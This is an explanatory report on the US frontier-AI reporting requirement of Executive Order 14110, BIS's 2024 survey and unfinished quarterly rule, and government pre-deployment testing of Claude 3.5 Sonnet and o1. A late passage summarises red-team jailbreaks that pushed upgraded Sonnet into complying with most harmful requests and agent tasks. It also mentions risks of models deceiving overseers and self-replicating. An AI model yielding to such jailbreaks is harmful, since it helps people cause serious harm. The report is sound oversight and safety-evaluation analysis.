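# Did mandatory US frontier-model reporting improve safety without a power to halt models?

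## What companies had to report, and what the government could not do

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, established this requirement. It also applied to owners of the largest computing clusters. Companies reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The requirement did not give officials the power to stop a training run or a release.

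Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) listed it among 78 of his predecessor's actions to be revoked. A White House fact sheet that month, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), cited the order's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for AI companies as the reason.

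### Why Washington wanted to know

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2023 the government knew little about which ones were under construction, who was building them, how well protected they were and what dangerous abilities they had. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through computing hardware, before the order only the companies knew the specifics of their frontier training runs, including how they kept them secure.

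Before the order, the White House had relied on voluntary commitments. At a July 2023 meeting there, the leading developers agreed to steps that included letting outsiders red-team their systems before release. (In a red-team test, people try to make a model show dangerous abilities or failures.) A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it likes. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, told NPR that the administration wanted more because companies "can't grade their own homework" (*Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*, Michigan Public, 2023). In September 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. Senators later included that testimony in the findings of a bill. The order addressed the government's lack of information but did little about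 its lack of authority.

The models in question were legally called "dual-use foundation models". The term covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many contexts, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples were helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if it had safeguards to stop people from using them.

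When BIS later proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), it gave a rather different account of why it needed the information, putting military supply first. It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were adopting AI, so the government had to know how many US companies could build these models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It put misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors last. That ordering probably reflects the statute behind the requirement, a law about defence supply, more than the White House's concerns.

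### What section 4.2(a) demanded

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring the information, and BIS sent out a first mandatory survey in January 2024. The duty fell on any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one, and it was continuous. Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned work to train, develop or produce such models, and the physical and cyber protections that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training;
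- who owned and who held the model weights, and how the company protected them (weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, so a thief who copies them has more or less copied the model);
- how each developed model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and computing power. A neighbouring provision, section 4.2(c), concerned foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services, and it rested on a different statute.

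Nobody can measure "serious risk" in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computation as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. The requirement applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations in total, or 10^23 for a model that learned mainly from biological sequence data. CIO Dive, a trade publication, wrongly gave this total as a rate per second. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at full speed, would reach the 10^26 model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks.

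The 10^26 threshold probably covered no model on the market the day Biden signed the order. According to CIO Dive, a senior official told reporters this and called the threshold a primarily forward-looking step for the next generation of models. Scientific American expected it to cover the next version of GPT, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT.

Section 4.2(a) required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not require them to run any. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the federal government might detect and respond to AI-related threats, interprets the order the same way. Some of the press got this wrong, including Zahn (2023), who told ABC News readers in *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are* that AI companies must conduct safety tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's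 standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests "that the company has conducted" in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Once the guidance existed, they had to report results from relevant tests based on it, but again only if somebody had run such tests. A company that tested nothing would have had no results to report, while the company that tested most rigorously would have had the most unfavorable results to disclose. In principle, this gave companies a reason to test less, though the large developers had already promised to do some testing.

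Section 4.2(a) also set no deadline tied to release. It required companies to report "on an ongoing basis". Michigan Public, however, reported that companies would have to share results before releasing risky systems. In a summary reprinted in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), the White House promised that the measures would make systems safe "before companies make them public".

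### Section 705 and the power to compel reports

A president needs a statute to compel private companies to answer questions. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law for the nation's defence. Critics disputed that it covered AI safety reports. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, explains that the Act contains many different authorities, some of them narrow, despite its reputation as a law for commandeering factories.

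The reporting requirement relied on section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555). It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS.

Under this power, officials can obtain only information that is necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. Since a 2003 amendment, administering the Act has expressly included studying whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a similar rule for its own surveys. So the law already barred duplicate data collection, although it seems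 doubtful that a company's blog post or voluntary briefing would count as authoritative data.

BIS treats every survey answer as confidential by default. Officials may not publish or disclose information that a company has asked them to protect unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from reading the reports, and much of the later argument about their value has had to proceed without them.

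A person who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000 (it was $1,000 until 1992), up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal law on fines may allow more. For a Class A misdemeanour, the grade that normally carries a one-year maximum sentence, it sets a limit of $200,000 for an organisation (U.S. Code, 2011) and $100,000 for an individual (U.S. Code, *Sentence of fine*). Applying those limits to section 705 is an inference, and the fines law has exceptions. Even these fines would be small for the companies over the thresholds, all of which BIS described as well-resourced, so the prison term is probably the more serious threat.

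### Two meanings of "enforcement"

Much of the early criticism was that the order lacked enforcement. Federal News Network's *Red Teams, watermarks and GPUs* called the red-team provision "a standard with no enforcement mechanism". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the order lacked an enforcement and implementation mechanism. CIO Dive reported that it set no consequences for businesses that fail to comply. These complaints tend to conflate two legally distinct powers.

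The government had legal authority to demand information from companies and punish refusal. If a company ignored BIS, the bureau could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court for an order, and the court could punish disobedience as contempt. Wilful refusal was also a crime. The statute sets penalties for failing to comply, but the executive order names none, which may have misled reporters.

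The reporting requirement did not give the government the power to halt a model, meaning the legal authority to stop or delay its training or release. If a company had told BIS that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that it would release the model the next morning, the company would have complied in full. BIS could have asked more questions and alerted other agencies, but neither section 4.2(a) nor section 705 would have let it forbid the release.

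Section 706 of the Act comes closest to a power to halt models. It lets the President ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to. But training or releasing a dangerous model did not violate the reporting requirement, so an injunction enforcing that requirement could only have forced a company to report.

Nothing in section 4.2(a) supports the claim in Zahn's article that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying test result. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* (2023) found it unclear what action, if any, the government could take over bad results. Axios also noted that the order did not create a licensing regime for the most advanced models, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had embraced. White House officials told NPR that Congress would have to legislate the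 missing enforcement power.

The government may still have had some way to stop a model. The same officials mentioned further enforcement mechanisms within executive authority, and a president in an emergency might have tried other parts of the Defense Production Act or another law. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Act among the more promising existing powers but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

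### The dispute over the reports' value

Sceptics argue that companies would have shared this information anyway, so a legal duty only added paperwork, which changed nothing because nobody could halt a model on the strength of a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a paper broadly in favour of reporting, notes that several leading developers had already committed to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and that some had promised the UK government early or priority access to models. Other critics objected to the burden. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned in The Washington Times (2023) that red tape on AI could stall American innovation. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because the more the reports repeated what companies already shared, the less likely they were to be a heavy burden.

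Defenders answer that a legal duty differs from a promise, even when the two overlap in content, because a company can drop the promise when it matters most. They add that the voluntary commitments did not obviously cover everything in the requirement, for example training plans, the protection of weights and the location of clusters. They say the requirement gave the government information it had lacked, a legal precedent for asking, and an open channel to the companies if something went wrong. *AI Emergency Preparedness* puts most weight on the red-team results, which could alert officials to an unexpected danger with national security implications. A later Lawfare article describes the problem such a channel is meant to solve: the labs increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare.

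### Five questions to ask of a report

Most of this disagreement is about facts, and most of it is covered by five questions about what would have to be true for a report to make anyone safer. These questions do not cover the precedent set by requiring reports, which could matter even if every individual report was useless.

1. Was it new to the government? The comparison is with what officials already had through voluntary sharing, including the work of the AI Safety Institute (AISI, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers. A report that repeats known facts may still add a little, since the typical BIS survey has an official of the company certify that the answers are complete and correct.

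2. Did it cover the danger? A model whose training stayed below the threshold (10^26 operations, or 10^23 for one that learned mainly from biological sequence data) fell outside the requirement however capable it was, and a danger that nobody tested for would not show up in the test results. The interim list of test areas was also narrower than the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It named biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, and self-replication but not deception of human overseers.

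3. Did it arrive in time? Training plans came early by design, and a cluster report could come earlier still. Test results could exist only once there was a model to test, and with no deadline before release they could in principle arrive after the public had the model.

4. Could someone understand it? In October 2023 White House officials told NPR that they still needed to recruit more specialised talent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* called the whole field of safety testing nascent, which means that even an expert reader might not have known what a given result implied.

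5. Could someone act on it? A halt is the most drastic response to bad news, but there are others. BIS's own list included investing in defences against a dangerous capability and making sure that adequate safeguards against theft or misuse were in place. An official can also telephone the company and ask it to wait, which works for as long as the company is willing to listen.

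## The 2024 survey and the quarterly rule that was never finished

BIS sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, saying that companies would have to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for officials to review. The requirement was narrower and covered only the largest models. WIRED noted that she did not say what the government might do with the information.

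The same article suggested that the government might be the first to know when work on GPT-5 really began. Defenders of the requirement hoped for roughly this kind of knowledge about frontier models, which the government had lacked in 2023. They call it situational awareness. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, later explained to Klein (2025) why the government had lacked it, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast episode. He said nuclear weapons, radar, GPS and the early internet were all developed with Defense Department money, so the government understood them and could influence their direction. It had not paid for frontier AI, so by default it had neither that understanding nor that influence.

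A mandatory report can give officials some of the understanding that a funder would have had, but none of the influence. How much understanding the 2024 reports provided depends on who answered, what BIS asked and what officials learned from the replies, and there is little public information about any of these.

### Who received the survey, and what it asked

BIS does not appear to have published a list of recipients. In its later Federal Register notice, it said only that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, refers to "select companies". WIRED named OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies that would have to disclose sensitive projects, but it did so before anyone had answered the survey and did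 not claim to have seen a list. Buchanan told Klein that the duty really applied only to "the top couple labs", which, taken literally, would be two or three firms.

BIS had to choose the recipients itself, so the survey could only gather information about companies that officials already knew of. It would have missed any other developer, even one the order covered. This probably mattered little in early 2024, when training at that scale took so much money and hardware that most of the likely companies were well known. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper.

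Officials also could not learn much about foreign developers from a survey of American industry. Buchanan said the White House had been watching DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, since about November 2023, when DeepSeek released its first coding system. DeepSeek sent no reports to BIS, so whatever officials knew about it came from its public releases and sources that Buchanan did not discuss.

Outsiders know the questions only in outline. BIS said the survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", so it presumably covered training plans, security, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. Wilson Sonsini treated the survey as a guide to what BIS would ask companies in future. The blank form may have been public, since BIS's notice refers readers to a federal database of earlier surveys under the same paperwork clearance.

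Raimondo told Reuters that companies had 30 days to reply (Shepardson, 2024). A company that received the survey on the day BIS issued it had until 25 February 2024. Some companies may have received theirs a little later, since the Reuters story described the requests as about to go out.

"Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me," Raimondo said in the same story. Her remark suggests that a legal duty to report can be useful regardless of what the reports contain, because a company's silence becomes a warning sign. When sharing is voluntary, a company can stay silent for many innocent reasons, such as a cautious lawyer or a busy month. The White House did not mention any company refusing in its later accounts.

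Officials promised more than a survey could deliver. In *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024), an Associated Press story published by The Star, Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to meet that bar. But the survey only asked companies what they had found, and the order behind it set no safety standard and no deadline before release.

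On 29 January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information". The order required them to report on an ongoing basis, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent only one questionnaire, which its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called a "pilot survey". A model that a company trained in the summer of 2024 could have appeared in the February answers only as a plan. BIS may have asked the companies for updates, but it has not said so publicly.

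### What officials disclosed about the answers

The fullest official account of the survey answers is one sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet of 30 October. It reports that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training. The Commerce Department published the same sentence in its own summary.

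This one-sentence summary is good evidence that companies replied and that their replies covered those subjects. It omits how companies protected their model weights, which they also had to report, but a summary this short could easily leave that out. It also doesn't include the number of companies, any findings, or any decision that followed from a report.

BIS's September notice offers some indirect clues. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at that time. That range is surprisingly wide, because BIS had legally required the leading companies to report this information more than seven months earlier. The zero is especially odd, because seven weeks later the White House said that companies had reported clusters capable of training such models. The definitions had changed slightly between the order and the proposed rule, so a cluster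 could count under the order but not under the rule, although this seems unlikely to explain the whole range.

BIS also said that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a public article on large-scale models by the research group Epoch AI rather than its own survey.

One explanation is that BIS learned little more from the survey than it could have from Epoch's article. On this evidence, I think it is somewhat more likely that BIS kept the estimate vague and cited a public source because it could not reveal confidential answers.

 

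If almost no model in use had crossed the threshold, the companies' red-team results may have come from models still in development, or from smaller models that the requirement did not strictly cover. WIRED cited a Congressional Research Service report suggesting that 10^26 operations was slightly more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so the leading models of the day were probably just under the threshold. Companies may therefore have told BIS more than they had to.

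Buchanan said in a 2025 interview that the labs had not known the requirement was coming and that not all of them were thrilled. He also said that some chief executives estimated that sharing the test results had taken one day of employee work. He meant this as proof that the burden was light, but it also suggests that the labs put little work into their answers. An employee can gather and forward existing test reports in a day, but can hardly write a new analysis for the government.

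Buchanan described the requirement but gave no example of anything officials had learned or done because of it. This is only weak evidence that no examples exist, because the Defense Production Act restricts what officials may disclose.

*AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024) is a freedom-of-information request for the reports themselves, sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in July 2024. It covered records from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company that had reported. The request's public page shows a reply from the institute but no company reports. BIS ran the survey, so the institute may not have held them. Holmes chose the company names, so they do not confirm who received the survey.

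Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company reported a dangerous ability unknown to officials, whether a company left something out, who in government read the answers, or whether anyone contacted a company because of them. The public record might look the same if a report had led an official to talk a company out of a risky release or if nobody had read the reports at all. The proposed rule is easier to judge because BIS published its text.

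### How the quarterly rule would have worked

BIS announced the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The main change was that companies would have to come forward without waiting for BIS to identify them. The duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It could also have applied to universities and research centres.

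1. A person or organisation came under the rule by carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or by acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. A plan to do either within six months was enough. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.
2. The company emailed BIS a notice by the next quarterly date: 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January. The notice had to include plans for the following six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover everything planned until 15 October.
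3. BIS sent questions about training, security, weights, red-team results and other safety matters. The company had 30 calendar days to answer.
4. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, BIS could demand a corrected version within 14 days, as many times as necessary.
5. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days to respond and could ask for more time.
6. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

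The first email would only have identified the activity. Nearly all the safety information would have come from companies' answers to BIS's questions, and the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send them. If BIS staff had taken six weeks to write the questions, everything that followed would have been six weeks later.

Some technical details affected who had to report. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without that convention, one company could have counted half as many operations as another for the same run. BIS also excluded "sparsity", in which a chip skips some calculations and so reaches a higher advertised speed.

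The proposed rule's definition of training covered both initial training and later fine-tuning. But the reporting threshold was a single run above 10^26 operations, and the rule did not say whether a developer had to add up several runs on the same model. A developer that trained a model in stages might have argued that no single run exceeded the threshold. BIS could have resolved this with one more sentence in a final rule.

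BIS raised the network speed in the cluster definition from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, which could bring in clusters spread over neighbouring buildings.

BIS left out models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order had set a threshold a thousand times lower, and said it would deal with them in a separate survey. Until then, the quarterly notices would have missed a class of models that the order had singled out for extra caution. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had already made the wider point in the WIRED article that a model can be dangerous without crossing a computing threshold.

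### What BIS would have known, and when

The quarterly schedule would have worked well for some information and badly for the rest. A cluster exactly at the size threshold would need 11.6 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum speed, the run would take about 29 days.

Suppose that two companies each use such a cluster. The first decides in March to start training on 1 June. The second decides on 1 May and starts on 10 May. Suppose also that BIS sends its questions as early as it can, on the day it receives each notice.

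| Date | Company that planned in March | Company that decided in May |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Notifies BIS of its plan | Has no plan to report |
| 10 May | | Starts training |
| 15 May | Answers due on plans and security | |
| 1 June | Starts training | |
| 8 June | | Finishes training |
| 30 June | Finishes training | |
| 15 July | Notifies BIS of the finished run | Notifies BIS for the first time |
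| 14 August | Answers due, including test results | First answers due |

BIS learns of the first company's training run almost seven weeks before it starts and has the company's answers about security more than two weeks before it starts, so officials could warn the company about a weakness in its defences before there were any weights to steal.

After the run ended, the second company would have five weeks to tell BIS about it and more than nine weeks to submit its first answers. If those answers were incomplete, the company could send a corrected version on 28 August and clarifications a week later.

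The red-team results would come late in both cases. Even the company that gave notice in April would not have to send BIS any results until 14 August. If it released the model on 1 August, the public would have it two weeks before that deadline. A company could send results sooner, and the AI Safety Institute was starting to test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but the rule required neither.

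The second case was not very likely in 2024. Companies usually planned runs of this size well ahead, and a company that owned a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster itself, so BIS would have known that the company had the means for such a run. BIS would have had less warning if the company rented its computing power. The cluster's owner would have reported the hardware, but BIS would not necessarily have learned which customer was about to train a model on it.

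Faster hardware would have made the problem worse. A cluster ten times the threshold size, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would need just under three days for 10^26 operations, so it could complete about thirty such runs between quarterly dates. The order required Commerce to update its thresholds, but raising them would not by itself have brought the notices closer to a release.

BIS had chosen quarterly notices to balance timely information against a predictable workload for companies, and it asked the public to suggest alternatives. The obvious alternative was to require a notice some days before a large run starts and test results some days before release. BIS could also have used its existing powers to send a separate survey at any time, but it would first have had to know that there was something to ask about.

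### The cost and the objections

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Buchanan had mentioned a single day, but he was referring to sharing test results, while BIS's estimate covered a whole year of notices, answers and corrections. Either amount was tiny for companies that could afford such training runs.

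The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, still urged BIS in a formal comment on the rule to withdraw the reporting requirements. It argued that they would burden developers, could stifle innovation and would threaten proprietary business information.

Judging by BIS's own numbers, the first complaint is weak for the companies the rule would have covered at the start, but it is stronger for later years. BIS expected the number of covered developers to grow as the technology advanced, and said only that updated thresholds "may limit" the increase. If BIS had updated them too slowly, smaller companies would have had to do the same paperwork with fewer people.

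The worry about proprietary information deserves more weight. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The reports would have put the leading companies' training plans, cluster locations and defences around model weights in one place, creating a new target for foreign intelligence services. BIS had justified the requirement partly by the danger of theft. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules limit what officials may publish, but they do not prevent theft. Whether this risk outweighed the benefit depends on how well BIS could protect the files, which the proposal left open.

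The foundation also thought that BIS was abusing the Defense Production Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had pressed Raimondo on the same point at a June 2024 hearing, according to the partial transcript in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Republicans and industry also saw the requirement as an overreach at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

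The requirement also had supporters. WIRED quoted some of them in January 2024, months before BIS proposed its rule, so they were commenting on the requirement in general. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that it was proportionate, since companies were spending billions on training while their chief executives warned of superintelligence within a couple of years. It seemed reasonable to him for the government to know what they were doing. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called reporting an important step but said that "much more is needed". Neither claimed that reporting alone would make a dangerous model safe.

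### A more ambitious design for reporting

Noam Kolt and nine co-authors had proposed a broader system earlier in 2024, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which such a system would cover, and two of his co-authors were based there. Their design differs from BIS's rule in who receives the reports, how detailed they are and how they are checked.

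Under BIS's rule, companies reported to the government alone. Kolt and his co-authors would also keep details of training runs and model design within government, but they would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and with developers that also report. This condition is meant to encourage companies to take part, since those that don't report wouldn't receive their rivals' information. Sharing would also help with a problem that BIS could not solve by itself. If one company discovers that a common safeguard fails, engineers at other companies who rely on it are the people who most need to know.

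Each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, so the design requires recipients to be able to protect sensitive information. Government recipients also need the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. The paper names BIS as one of several possible recipients and suggests that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better placed to receive reports in their own fields. BIS had long experience with confidential industry surveys but far less with judging the quality of biology tests on language models.

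That judgement depends heavily on detail. In the paper's biosecurity example, developers report how they ran a test, how many people took part and what skills they had. They also report whether the testers fine-tuned the model or gave it specialised biology tools, and how much the model added to what people could do without AI. A report that a model gave testers no meaningful help in making a pathogen would be fairly reassuring if experienced virologists had worked with a fine-tuned version for weeks, but much less so if two generalists had tried the model for an afternoon.

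BIS proposed asking companies for "the results" of red-team tests and a description of what they had done in response. The proposal's list of topics was open-ended, so officials could have asked for everything in the paper's example, but only if they had known they needed to.

To address misreporting, the paper also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate errors, and independent auditors, approved by regulators, who could help detect them. It suggests legal safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from their reports, which would make them more willing to disclose bad news. BIS's proposed text included neither auditors nor a safe harbour. The Defense Production Act let officials inspect records and premises, but the proposal set up no routine for doing so, and in practice BIS would have relied largely on the companies' word.

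BIS's approach was better than the paper's in two ways. BIS could compel companies to report, whereas one version of the paper's system relies on them volunteering. BIS also set a fixed calendar for reports, while Kolt and his co-authors leave open whether the timing should depend on a model's release date or on the abilities it shows. The fixed calendar was clear, even if test results could arrive after a model's release.

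None of this took effect, because BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, 101 days after the comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Even if BIS had finished by the new year, companies would have owed only one round of notices, on 15 January 2025, before the revocation. The first answers would have been due in mid-February at the earliest.

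## Did the reports repeat what companies already shared?

The quarterly rule never took effect, so the only mandatory reports known to have reached the government were the answers to BIS's 2024 survey, which were due around the end of February. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) didn't sign its first testing agreements until 29 August, so the survey answers cannot have repeated what AISI learned from its tests. They may still have repeated what companies had told officials privately. Duplication is a more serious concern for the reports that BIS hoped to collect from 2025 onwards, when AISI would have been testing some of the same models.

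In early 2024, the main publicly documented arrangement for voluntary sharing was a set of promises companies had made at the White House the previous summer.

### The promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined them. Elon Musk's company xAI did not sign.

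According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies made eight commitments. Four of them overlap with the reporting requirement:

- to red-team major new models before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff;
- to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with each other;
- to protect unreleased model weights, for example by limiting staff access and watching for insider threats;
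- to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations.

The companies had committed to test for dangers in the four areas named in the 2023 order, as well as for chemical and radiological risks, bias and discrimination. So a company that kept its promise would already have run the tests whose results BIS later asked for. The overlap was deliberate, since the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

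But the companies promised to run these tests and publish something about them, not to tell the government everything they found. They could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. That exception is sensible, but officials would most want to see those results. The companies agreed only to "engage closely" with governments "as appropriate". None of them promised to send officials a training plan or the location of a cluster. They promised to guard their weights, but not to tell the government how they did it.

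Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only when a company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

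Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their agreements with AISI. All 16 companies belonged to AISI's consortium, a large forum for industry and researchers, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the companies gave the government non-public information through it.

The companies did worst on weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives their average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure must be wrong, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, which caps the average at 20.8%.

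A zero here means that a company published no evidence about its security, which may still have been excellent. Companies have good reason not to publish their security details. This is also a strong argument for a confidential mandatory report, since a company can tell BIS how it protects its weights without telling anyone who might steal them. The survey covered this subject when voluntary disclosure was most limited.

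### What AISI's testers saw

The agreements of August 2024 gave the government access to the models themselves, which neither the commitments nor the reporting requirement had offered. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would receive access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their public release, and would suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

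That autumn, AISI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their initial findings before its model's release and published them afterwards.

The testers asked the models questions and also ran them as agents that could take a series of steps with software tools in an isolated environment. In AISI's cyber test of o1, for example, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

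The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the best of the models the testers used for comparison in that exercise, including earlier models from the same company.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
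| "Apprentice" cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are small. On the 40 cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and its best rival solved 14. The clearest increase in a dangerous skill came from o1, which solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

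In biology, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions. When AISI gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute withheld its own biology findings for both models, so the governments knew more than they published.

The most worrying results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. The testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe an attack that the UK institute had developed against the previous version of Sonnet. Without any changes, the attack got the new version to comply with 77.8% of requests from a public set of harmful prompts on the first try, and with 97.8% within five tries. A separate attack raised compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. Both institutes noted that other companies'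 models had similar weaknesses.

Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. The public documents do not show whether it changed anything in response. The institutes did not advise for or against release, and they warned in their report against treating the results as indicating whether the model was safe to release. AISI, like BIS, had no power to halt a model.

### How much a short test can show

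Neither institute disclosed how many days of access it had. In their reports, both mentioned only a "limited period" and warned that users with more time would probably get more out of the models.

The version of o1 that the testers received also often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its output, so the testers had to build workarounds. It lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, and the institutes did not test any safeguards for o1. Its 50% score in software engineering, compared with 67% for the best rival, may partly reflect these faults.

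NIST's summary and the technical report on o1 give different scores for the model on apprentice-level cyber challenges. The summary gives 36%, ten percentage points behind the best rival, while the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46%, level with that rival. An official who read only the summary would have thought o1 was behind.

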